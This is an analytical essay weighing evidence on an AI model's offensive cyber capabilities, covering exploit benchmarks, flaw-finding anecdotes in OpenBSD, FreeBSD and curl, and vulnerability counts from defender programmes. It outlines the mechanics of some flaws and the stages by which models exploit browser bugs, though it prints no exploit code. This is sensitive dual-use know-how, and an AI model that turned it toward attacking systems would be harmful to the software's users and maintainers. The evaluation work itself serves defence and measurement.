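| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

If the two models were equally good and five of their twenty combined attempts succeeded, Mythos Preview would have more successes than the other model exactly half the time. To reliably distinguish a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 20%, AISI would need roughly 300 attempts with each, at up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

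Even 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 isn't strong evidence on its own. If two equally good models had nine successes between them, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time. For Cooling Tower, where Epoch AI gives 0 of 10 for every other model, the figure is 21%. Both results point the same way, so together they are stronger evidence, but the ranges alone couldn't establish a seven-month lead.

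The average number of steps completed uses more of the data, because a run that stops at step 25 raises it more than one that stops at step 5. The early Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 tied on that measure at around 22 of 32 steps, according to The Decoder.

AISI's expert-level puzzles have the same weakness. AISI first reported 73% for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI reported 66.7% for GPT-5.5, plus or minus 15.9 points. By 30 April the order had reversed, with GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Mythos Preview at 68.6%. The percentages would fit a set of 21 tasks, which would put the models less than one task apart.

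### The harder tests

The best evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 comes from ExploitBench, which appeared in mid-May, after Point Estimate's article. Lee and Brumley counted how many of the 41 browser flaws each model could take to each stage of exploitation, using the best of three attempts.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 |
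| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 |
| Reached memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 |

This fits the formula, because the models tie at the easiest stage, where neither fails, and are far apart at the three hardest. If the two models had been equally likely to be the one that succeeded on each of the 18 flaws, the chance of it being Mythos Preview all 18 times would have been about 1 in 260,000.

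The successes were also fairly repeatable, with a median of two in three attempts on those 18 flaws. When the researchers added automatic reminders, the total fell to 16, but some of these were different flaws, so Cheng and colleagues count 21 of the 41 across both setups. GPT-5.5 never ran its own code in either.

ExploitGym supports the same conclusion less strongly. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the benchmark's 898 flaws, about ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which exploited 15. But Opus 4.6 wasn't the best earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 exploited 54 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, so the jump was much smaller for the field as a whole than for Anthropic.

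Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, 157 successes to 120, is probably too large to be luck. Wang and colleagues report that the two models shared 91 successes, which leaves 66 flaws that only Mythos Preview exploited and 29 that only GPT-5.5 did. Two equally good models would produce a split this lopsided less than once in a thousand tries. When the researchers switched the standard defences back on and repeated the successful tasks, 45 of Mythos Preview's exploits still worked, against 21 of GPT-5.5's.

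Three details weaken the case a little:

- GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12, and Wang and colleagues consider kernel exploits an especially important sign of advanced skill.
- If any route to the hidden string counts, including flaws other than the supplied one, the totals are 226 and 210. An attacker who only wanted to get in would have seen little difference.
- Anthropic ran its own models, and Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions that the others didn't have.

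Epoch AI says that much of Mythos Preview's lead in the index comes from two benchmarks, AISI's ranges and the smart-contract test SCONE-bench. The SCONE-bench result deserves some caution because Mythos Preview's perfect score comes from the newer set of 12 contracts, not the 405 that Epoch AI describes. A model with a true success rate of 90% would get all 12 right more than a quarter of the time.

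### CyberGym

The two sides disagree most directly about CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Point Estimate called the CyberGym result the strongest evidence against a large jump. CyberGym had enough earlier results to give a fairly precise trend, and Mythos Preview was almost exactly on it. The choice of checkpoint doesn't seem to explain this, since CyberGym apparently used the launch version, according to the comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*

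Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated at 83% and suspects that even its adjusted ceiling of 95% is too high. The instructions don't make it very clear that a model must use the flaw in the description, and Anthropic reports that leading models crash the program at least 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Many of the remaining failures may therefore be crashes that used a different flaw.

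The assumed ceiling matters because equal gaps in score don't mean equal gaps in ability. A model that scores 83% is 17 points below a ceiling of 100% but only 2 points below a ceiling of 85%. Dividing each score by the ceiling and converting the result to the logit scale gives the following gaps between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

| Test | Assumed ceiling | Gap on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|
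| CyberGym | 100% | 0.09 |
| CyberGym | 95% | 0.12 |
| CyberGym | 85% | 0.54 |
| ExploitGym | 100% | 0.32 |
| ExploitGym | 65% | 0.35 |

If CyberGym's ceiling were 85%, the same scores would imply a gap six times as large as Point Estimate's method assumes, though nobody has shown that the ceiling is that low. ExploitGym's gap would hardly change, because both models score far below either ceiling. Epoch AI likewise found that its results weren't sensitive to ExploitGym's ceiling as long as it was at least 50%.

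The 1.3-point difference on CyberGym is also only about 20 of 1,507 tasks, and chance could produce a gap that size if each model had been tested on its own random sample of tasks.

Epoch AI has the better argument, and it doesn't rest entirely on saturation. CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program by triggering a known flaw, while Anthropic's main claim was about what Mythos Preview could do after the crash. Models can tie at triggering known flaws and still differ greatly at exploiting them, and ExploitBench found such a gap. Some public commentary had claimed roughly that every kind of hacking skill jumped at once, and CyberGym is still decent evidence against that.

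### Ahead of which trend?

A model can be months ahead of its developer's earlier models but about level with the industry. Anthropic's chart of general ability put Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead, but it included only Anthropic's models. Point Estimate estimated the model's score on Epoch AI's general index, which covers all developers, and got a lead of about one month, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Swapping in tests it considered better raised the estimate to two months. These figures concern general ability, so they don't contradict a longer lead in exploit development.

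The choice of date can also inflate the lead. Point Estimate dated other models by their general release but used the announcement date for Mythos Preview, which had no general release. Developers often have a model working weeks or months before the public gets it, so a model dated by its announcement looks early compared with the others. The same problem affects any estimate that dates Mythos Preview to 7 April.

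AISI has a separate trend based on time horizons. It estimates how long each of its puzzles would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both substantially above that trend line, which is evidence against calling either of them on trend.

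AISI can't say how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI also doesn't know whether the two models are a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one. If the trend has sped up, "seven months ahead" measures the distance from the old trend, and later models may be ahead of it too.

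### Equal tokens or equal money

Point Estimate raised one objection that harder tests don't resolve. GPT-5.5 cost about a fifth to a quarter as much per token as Mythos Preview, so a comparison at equal token budgets allows more spending on Mythos Preview. Models kept making progress on AISI's ranges up to the 100-million-token limit, so GPT-5.5 could plausibly have matched or beaten the early Mythos Preview at the same cost.

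Spending made less difference on ExploitBench. An average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5's runs usually stalled before they used up their turns. The reminders raised GPT-5.5's average cost to $67, but it still never ran its own code.

The exception was a WebAssembly flaw from 2024, the only one that GPT-5.5 fully exploited in Lee and Brumley's study. Mythos Preview succeeded on all three attempts, at a median cost of $43. GPT-5.5 succeeded once, running in OpenAI's coding tool, at a cost of $17.80.

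## What can a single case prove?

People first became alarmed about Mythos Preview because it found a handful of flaws in well-known software and sometimes exploited them. Trend lines leave out these cases. Critics responded with cases in which cheaper models recognised the same flaws, or in which Mythos Preview found almost nothing. The reports are mostly accurate, but people on both sides drew broader conclusions from them than a single case can support.

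### Successes and failures

A verified success proves that a model can do something, but it is poor evidence of how often the model will succeed. A model that succeeds on average once per thousand attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, and that success would look as impressive in a blog post as one from a model that never fails.

A success also can't show that the ability is new, because an older model or an ordinary security tool might have succeeded on the same target if anyone had tried it.

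How much a failure reveals depends on whether there was anything to find. Suppose a tool has a 50% chance of catching each flaw in a program. It will find nothing every time if the program has no flaws, half the time if it has one, and 3% of the time if it has five. So finding nothing is strong evidence against the tool only when evaluators know the program has flaws. Even then, a few failures leave the success rate uncertain. If a model fails all eight attempts at a known flaw, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 0% to 37%.

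Five questions help in judging any particular case:

- Who verified it?
- How many attempts did it take?
- How much did people and the scaffold contribute?
- Did anyone try an older model under the same conditions?
- Who gains from the story?

### Anthropic's two best-known cases

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is in the code that tracks which pieces of a message have arrived. It combines two small mistakes with the fact that computer counters have a fixed number of digits and wrap round like a car's odometer. An attacker can therefore choose a value that meets two conditions that should exclude each other, and so crash the machine.

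The other case is simpler. It is a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system. The code for sharing files over a network copies data from an incoming message into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider with no account full control of the machine.

The main strength of both cases is that anyone can inspect the flaws, which the projects have patched. In April, outsiders could check very few of Anthropic's other findings. One they couldn't check was a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual computers apart. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details but published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the document describing the flaw. They promised to release such documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maker.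 80,000 Hours considers these commitments a sign of confidence, since Anthropic would lose credibility if it couldn't back them up. A hash can prove that Anthropic already had the document in April, but the flaw could still turn out to be trivial.

The number of attempts is harder to interpret. The thousand runs of the OpenBSD search were spread across different files, so perhaps only a few involved a close look at the faulty code. The success rate on the file containing that code could be far above one in a thousand, but Anthropic's account of the search doesn't give it.

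People contributed little after choosing the target and writing the opening prompt. Standard software helped more. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects them reliably, so the model could use it to test its guesses.

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with older models on building exploits. Besides the Firefox test, it ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control of the program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. But Anthropic's account of the OpenBSD search includes no comparable result for an older model, so it doesn't show that finding the flaw required Mythos Preview.

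Anthropic benefits if customers and governments believe its models are unusually powerful. That is a good reason to ask how it chose its examples and to give less weight to claims that nobody else can check. The patched flaws are real regardless of this incentive.

### Small models with hints

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding software flaws, ran the missing comparison within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the faulty function from each operating system, explained its context, and asked eight small or cheap models to look for security problems. Each model had one reply and no tools. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, which is tiny by current standards. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and another partly explained it.

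This test keeps the flaw the same and changes the model, but it also changes the amount of help, since Mythos Preview had to find the function first. A reader's comment on *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, a blog post from April, quotes AISLE's caveats. One is that its hints told models to consider "wraparound behavior", which is central to the OpenBSD flaw. AISLE called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

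The blog post left out those caveats and reported that all eight models had "discovered the same issue". It also listed the result twice, once from Fort and once from the head of another AI company. According to the same reader, the company head was only quoting Fort's experiment. Evaluators who collect anecdotes should check whether separate reports describe the same event.

A critic then gave one of the models the patched FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the check with six models, three times each. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that the models flagged the unpatched code in all 18 runs and the patched code in 12 of 18.

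With those error rates, a detection in a large search is very weak evidence of a flaw. If one function in a thousand had a serious flaw, a tool with the same rates would flag that function and about 666 sound ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because a freshly patched function closely resembles a faulty one and is an unusually hard test. Still, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tested Mythos Preview, found that models in general, when asked to find bugs, report some "whether the code has any or not". It considered Mythos Preview a clear improvement, especially at combining several flaws into a working demonstration.

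OpenAI's free model GPT-OSS-120b did much better than the average. It was right about the patched and unpatched FreeBSD code every time, and it was also the model that fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. But it failed a beginner's exercise that some smaller models passed. Fort calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier", and it is a good reason not to generalise from one case to a model's overall ability.

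Fort also asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave plausible answers, but nobody tested them. None proposed the method Mythos Preview had used to get round a shortage of space, and he suggests that Mythos Preview may have a real lead in this kind of engineering. The experiment is therefore evidence about recognising flaws and has little bearing on Anthropic's claims about exploits.

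### The same flaws without hints

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, removed most of the help. It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and eight attempts per file to find the vulnerability. By Semgrep's count, no model correctly found either flaw.

"Found neither" depends partly on strict grading, because some models came close. On the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight attempts, but only after reporting a different bug. GPT-5.4 twice named the right function as its main finding and described part of how the flaw worked. Semgrep gave these attempts the same grade as runs in which it had supplied only the function, and it said the models in those runs had identified the nature of the bug.

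Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* gives better evidence that the failures weren't due to the models alone. It used two of the same models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with a different scaffold. The model divided the file into sections, and a separate copy reviewed each section with access to the rest of the code. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of these runs but in none of Semgrep's eight. If the setup made no difference, the chance that all three successes would fall in Vidoc Security's runs would be 1 in 165.

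An older public model could therefore find Anthropic's subtlest example once someone chose the right file. Vidoc Security also sells a security product, and it didn't try to reproduce the exploits. It doesn't say how many false alarms the other sections produced either, which matters because the FreeBSD file had 42 sections.

AISLE followed up with a scanner that does not need a person to select a function. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes how a cheap model writes a briefing on each file, searches it for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. Three models took part in both of his FreeBSD tests. With the scanner, they detected the flaw in fewer runs (6 of 9, down from 9 of 9) but were much more useful because they raised fewer false alarms about the patched flaw (1 of 9, down from 4 of 9).

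| Test | Help given | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview | Whole project, with each run focused on one file | Found and exploited | Found |
| Fort, eight small or cheap models | Faulty function, context and hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 in full |
| Semgrep, five models | Right file | None fully correct | None fully correct |
| Vidoc Security, Opus 4.6 | Right file, which the model divided up | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
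| Vidoc Security, GPT-5.4 | Right file, which the model divided up | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Fort, six models with a scanner | Right file, with an AI-written briefing | 13 of 18 runs | No result reported |

None of these outside tests ran Mythos Preview, so they can't measure how far ahead it was. They also began with a flaw that Anthropic had already found. 80,000 Hours replies that others might have found the OpenBSD flaw but didn't. That is accurate history, but it proves less about the models, because we don't know whether anyone had pointed Opus 4.6 at that file before.

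AISLE later searched for unknown flaws by running its scanner on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. The scanner produced hundreds of candidates. Fort's team reviewed the top 30 to 40 and reported several bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. This shows that unknown flaws can be found cheaply, but not that the same scanner would have found the OpenBSD flaw.

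Semgrep's later comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, did include a Mythos model. It covers one type of flaw, in which a website lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. An older Claude model found 69% more of these flaws than the Mythos model, and the same share of its reports were correct. Semgrep warns that it graded the Mythos run differently and that the tool running Mythos was also looking for many other kinds of flaw. The result gives reason to doubt that Mythos models are best at finding every kind of flaw, but it isn't enough on its own to rank the models.

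### Whose success is it?

To find out how much the model contributed to a success, an evaluator has to change the scaffold and keep everything else the same. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) did this in the second experiment of *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws and had a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, look for them.

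The full system found all nine flaws. It included text patterns that flag suspicious code, a hand-made collection of inputs likely to cause crashes, and AddressSanitizer to confirm the crashes. When the researchers removed the patterns, the hand-made inputs and a step that tidied up the model's labels, the same model caused none of the nine crashes. It pointed to the right line for two flaws and named the right type for only one.

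Conventional techniques found seven of the nine flaws, and the only discovery credited to the model's own reading of the code duplicated one that another part of the system had made. An anecdote about the full system that read "tiny AI model finds every flaw" would therefore have been badly misleading.

Riegler and colleagues admit that the perfect score means little, because they had improved the system over five versions against the same nine flaws. An early version scored 100% by reading the names of the flaws in the program's comments. The more useful result is that, on the same target, the same model found all nine flaws with the scaffold and none without it. Since they tested only one small model, they can't say whether a larger one would have needed the scaffold.

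Scaffolds matter for stronger models too. Riegler and colleagues cite results in which the same model passed between about 20% and 80% of an 89-task test, depending on the scaffold. Dividing the credit between model and scaffold by percentage often makes no sense. If neither finds any flaws alone but together they find nine, both were necessary for all nine.

Anthropic's Firefox test ran a different model on the same task, so most of the credit for the extra exploits should go to Mythos Preview. Credit for finding the OpenBSD flaw is split more evenly between the model and the scaffold, because Opus 4.6 went from no successes to three out of three with a better scaffold.

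If a public scaffold lets older models find the same flaws, restricting the newest model prevents less misuse than it seems to. But building a good scaffold takes expertise, and a model that succeeds with a one-paragraph prompt lets people without that expertise find the flaws too.

### One flaw in curl

The sceptics' favourite anecdote is a scan of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, describes the scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan about 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report in early May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were behaviour already described in curl's documentation and one was an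 ordinary bug.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. He cautioned that he could judge only one project, and he thought highly of AI code analysis in general. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with few false alarms.

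The findings in this case were well verified, because the people who checked them know the code best and had no obvious reason to flatter or belittle Anthropic. Stenberg has praised AISLE, whose website lists curl as a customer, but that doesn't affect his team's verdict on the five findings. The comparison with older tools is the weak point because, as Stenberg noted, those tools went first, when there were more easy bugs to find.

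Many people replied that curl is one of the most heavily searched programs. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that AI tools were already very good at discovery and had found what Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. Mythos Preview found far more in Firefox, which also suggests that curl was an unusual target.

But curl still had flaws. Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. By the June release there were eighteen. AISLE claims to have found six of them and credits one to researchers using Anthropic's models. The May report had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, yet curl's *CVE-2026-10536* describes one of low severity. It had been in every release from 7.88.0 to 8.20.0, so it was almost certainly in the code that Mythos Preview scanned.

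The scan therefore missed real flaws, which makes it stronger evidence of a limitation than it seemed in May. It still can't show that Mythos Preview was worse than its rivals, because the other discoveries came from many people using many tools over several weeks, while the Mythos Preview result came from one scan run by someone else with an unknown budget.

The same thing happened in August. Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's security tool had returned an empty list. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), AISLE's system then produced 29 reports, and curl's team accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities within days. Stenberg had already published the empty results, so AISLE couldn't have chosen the comparison after seeing its own results, though it could choose whether to publicise it.

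*curl on OSS-Scanner* and Stenberg's other posts from that autumn describe a high-severity flaw, curl's first since October 2023, which a researcher at Anthropic reported on 15 September. The company's new scanning service had found it. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on the victim's machine. Stenberg doesn't know which model the service uses. Unless someone introduced the flaw after 24 August, it was there when Mythos found nothing more. An empty result from one scan is a poor guide to what the next scan will find, even when the same company makes both tools.

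Then in November the Anthropic service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability. The acceptance rate was low partly because curl had decided to apply a stricter definition of a vulnerability. Counting all 45 reports as vulnerabilities would overstate the result ninefold, but dismissing the other 40 as hallucinations would overlook 36 real bugs.

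### What tests can miss

Anecdotes are most valuable when a model is too capable for the available tests to measure, as Cheng and colleagues say Mythos Preview was in April. Anthropic's examples suggested that it was much better than earlier models at turning flaws into attacks, and ExploitBench confirmed this the following month with a grader that Anthropic didn't design. A developer that had waited for the benchmark would have made its release decision without the most important evidence.

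An expert can also notice things that a score doesn't record. Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, examined an exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for a browser flaw from 2023. Publicly known exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, while this one worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the same technique with someone who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique, so the model probably hadn't copied it.

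The benchmark couldn't have captured this. Its grader runs an exploit in only three rounds, and one that works 80% of the time would pass all three about half the time. An attacker who gets a single chance would care a great deal whether an exploit works 80% of the time or always. The grader also gives no credit for carrying out a plan that specialists had rejected.

Lee's opinion concerns one exploit, and his judgement that it was new depends on how well he knows the field. Stenberg, who also knows his field well, said in May that no AI had yet reported a new kind of vulnerability to curl, only new examples of familiar ones. Both can be right, because a model can use an ordinary flaw in a way that experts thought impractical.

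## What does a surge in discovered vulnerabilities show?

One impressive flaw may be a lucky find, but thousands can't all be. From April 2026, organisations with access to Mythos Preview fixed far more flaws than usual. Their counts show that AI can find real flaws faster than people can fix them. The counts are weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier models, because its users were also spending more, improving their tools and putting more people on the search.

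### The counts

Epoch AI looked at 21 notable organisations that used the model and counted their high- and critical-severity CVEs, which are entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected more growth because flaws take time to reach the catalogue.

The most detailed figures come from Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, which reports that Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. They credited 271 of the April fixes to Mythos Preview. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself. Roughly a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but went into different releases, a third came from other AI models, and a third came from older techniques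 such as fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Mythos Preview's total for the month was therefore about 308.

In its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks made the bolder claim that AI did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. The company was testing models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, with hundreds of its engineers involved, so the result can't be credited to Mythos Preview alone. A month later, in *A New Era of Security* (2026), the company more accurately called the work "model-assisted analysis".

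The company's bug counts make the claim plausible. It told Axios that it had found 75 bugs with the models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*). At its usual rate, it would find 60 to 120 in a year.

The totals for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, are much larger. In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives October figures of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, plus 5,500 from Anthropic's scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of these had been rated high or critical so far. The data come from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact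 to be at least five times higher. That is a guess, since the surveyed partners may have found more than the rest.

Other software shows the same pattern. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month and that major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Those totals include flaws from every source, so they can't measure any one model's contribution.

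### What counts as one flaw?

These totals use different units. Mozilla listed 316 of the bugs it fixed in Firefox 150 under three CVEs, so a CVE count would leave out nearly all of the largest well-documented success. Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 CVEs in one release, up from its usual five or so, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is about a fivefold rise, but the company's bug count suggests a rise of at least sevenfold.

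The choice of unit explains much of the disagreement over Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and tracks these credits carefully. But Cornelißen notes in *Glasswing* (2026) that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own software without a public record. A count of public credits therefore misses most of what the partners say they found.

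A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how many findings in open-source software have reached each stage of checking and repair. The table compares its latest update with the May figures, which eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) and Openwall (2026) recorded at the time.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
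| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, candidates rose by 65%, reports roughly tripled, and patches increased about six and a half times. Most of the candidates already existed in May, and the later growth in patches came largely from people working through them. Patch counts alone would therefore overstate how much discovery grew over the summer.

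The stages also need careful definitions. VulnCheck called the project a "staggering failure" partly because Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 findings as fixed. Cornelißen explains that those 217 are just the findings marked fixed in the ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 for which maintainers have released a patch.

VulnCheck also noticed that the number of duplicates in the ledger had jumped from 2 to about 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second entry for a bug that Anthropic had already found itself, so the jump isn't evidence for VulnCheck's interpretation that other people were finding the flaws first. Duplicates make up about 23% of the ledger's 7,349 entries, however, so the 37,966 candidates may include many repeats too.

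### Five factors in a count

The number of flaws on record is the product of five factors:

recorded flaws = money spent × candidates per dollar × share that are real × share not already known × share reported so far

The number of candidate vulnerabilities found per dollar comes closest to measuring skill at discovery, though it also depends on the scaffold and on how thoroughly others have searched the code. The total number of discovered vulnerabilities can rise a lot while the number of candidates per dollar stays the same.

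Epoch AI's 262% rise means that the May count was 3.62 times the baseline. Nobody has published how much the 21 organisations changed their spending on the search for flaws, but suppose they had tripled it. The number of recorded flaws per dollar would then have risen by about a fifth (3.62 / 3 = 1.21). On the same assumption, April's count of 2.42 times the baseline would mean that the number per dollar had fallen by about a fifth.

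Even a higher yield per dollar need not mean better discovery. Here are four invented ways to reach roughly the May figure:

| Factor | More money | Fewer false alarms | Faster reporting | Better discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | × 3.6 | × 3 | × 2 | × 1.2 |
| Candidates per dollar | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 2.5 |
| Share that are real | × 1 | × 1.2 | × 1 | × 1.2 |
| Share not already known | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
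| Share reported so far | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.8 | × 1 |
| Recorded flaws | × 3.6 | × 3.6 | × 3.6 | × 3.6 |

The calculation assumes that the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending. That is reasonable if the extra money goes into code that nobody has searched, but repeated searches of the same code find fewer new flaws each time. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model has a 50% chance of finding each one on every pass. On average, the first pass finds 50 flaws, the second finds 25 more and the third about 12 more. Tripling the budget therefore raises the total by about 75%, rather than the 200% that the calculation assumes. If most of the spending went on repeated searches like this, a 262% rise would be strong evidence of a better model.

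It is also unfair to compare models that searched the same code one after the other, because earlier searches leave fewer easy flaws to find. Mythos Preview had an advantage on some partners' code, which it searched first, and a disadvantage on curl, which it searched late.

Reporting delays make it hard to tell when flaws were found. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Some CVEs that appeared in April may therefore describe flaws found in January or February, before most partners had the model. Disclosure deadlines also change. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reports that Google's team of flaw hunters will shorten its deadline to 30 days in 2028. A shorter deadline brings publication forward, which can cause a temporary spike in published flaws even if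 discovery hasn't sped up.

### Why Epoch AI called the gain unclear

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, perhaps as good as an elite security researcher. It was less sure how much the model improved on its predecessors at a fixed budget, mainly because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits. Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, put more money into finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic later set up a fund with another $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

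Earlier models were already finding many vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries by early February. Firefox's monthly fixes had more than doubled before April. In May, Anthropic said that companies had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could use. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The companies were fixing their own code, while the maintainers, often volunteers, had to handle reports from outside, so the gap has little to do with the models.

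Some critics went further than Epoch AI. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier wrote that the belief that Mythos finds more flaws than other models is "just not true", and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. His complaint about secrecy is fair for the partners' totals, which outsiders still can't check, but less fair for open-source software, where Anthropic has since published many more individual findings. A lack of proof doesn't show that Mythos had no advantage, and there is some evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws.

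### Evidence of a better model

XBOW, a startup that sells AI penetration testing, ran one of the few direct comparisons. It asked models to find security problems in websites from the source code alone, and Mythos Preview substantially outperformed GPT-5.5. That skill is close to the one in dispute. XBOW also praised Mythos Preview's precision for a given number of tokens, but thought that GPT-5.5, which is much cheaper, was probably the better choice for most work.

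Anthropic has a private benchmark based on OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software. The model has to find a flaw and then exploit it as far as it can, and the lowest level of success is a crash. Epoch AI gives the crash rates:

| Model | Caused a crash |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% |

Mythos Preview failed 23.3% of the time and Opus 4.8 38.5%, so the stronger model had about two-fifths fewer failures. Unlike CyberGym, this test doesn't describe the flaw in advance, so it is better evidence of a model's ability to discover flaws. However, the test still combines finding a flaw with triggering it, and the failure rates don't account for the resources each model used. The results suggest a real but moderate improvement, and hardly any further gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

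The Firefox results support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Anthropic says that Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had searched first, so fewer easy flaws should have remained. But Mozilla's first experiments with its own system and Opus 4.6 were small. It then refined the prompts, ran the search on many machines in parallel and connected it to its bug-fixing process. Mozilla credits both the better models and its own improved methods, and its figures don't separate their effects.

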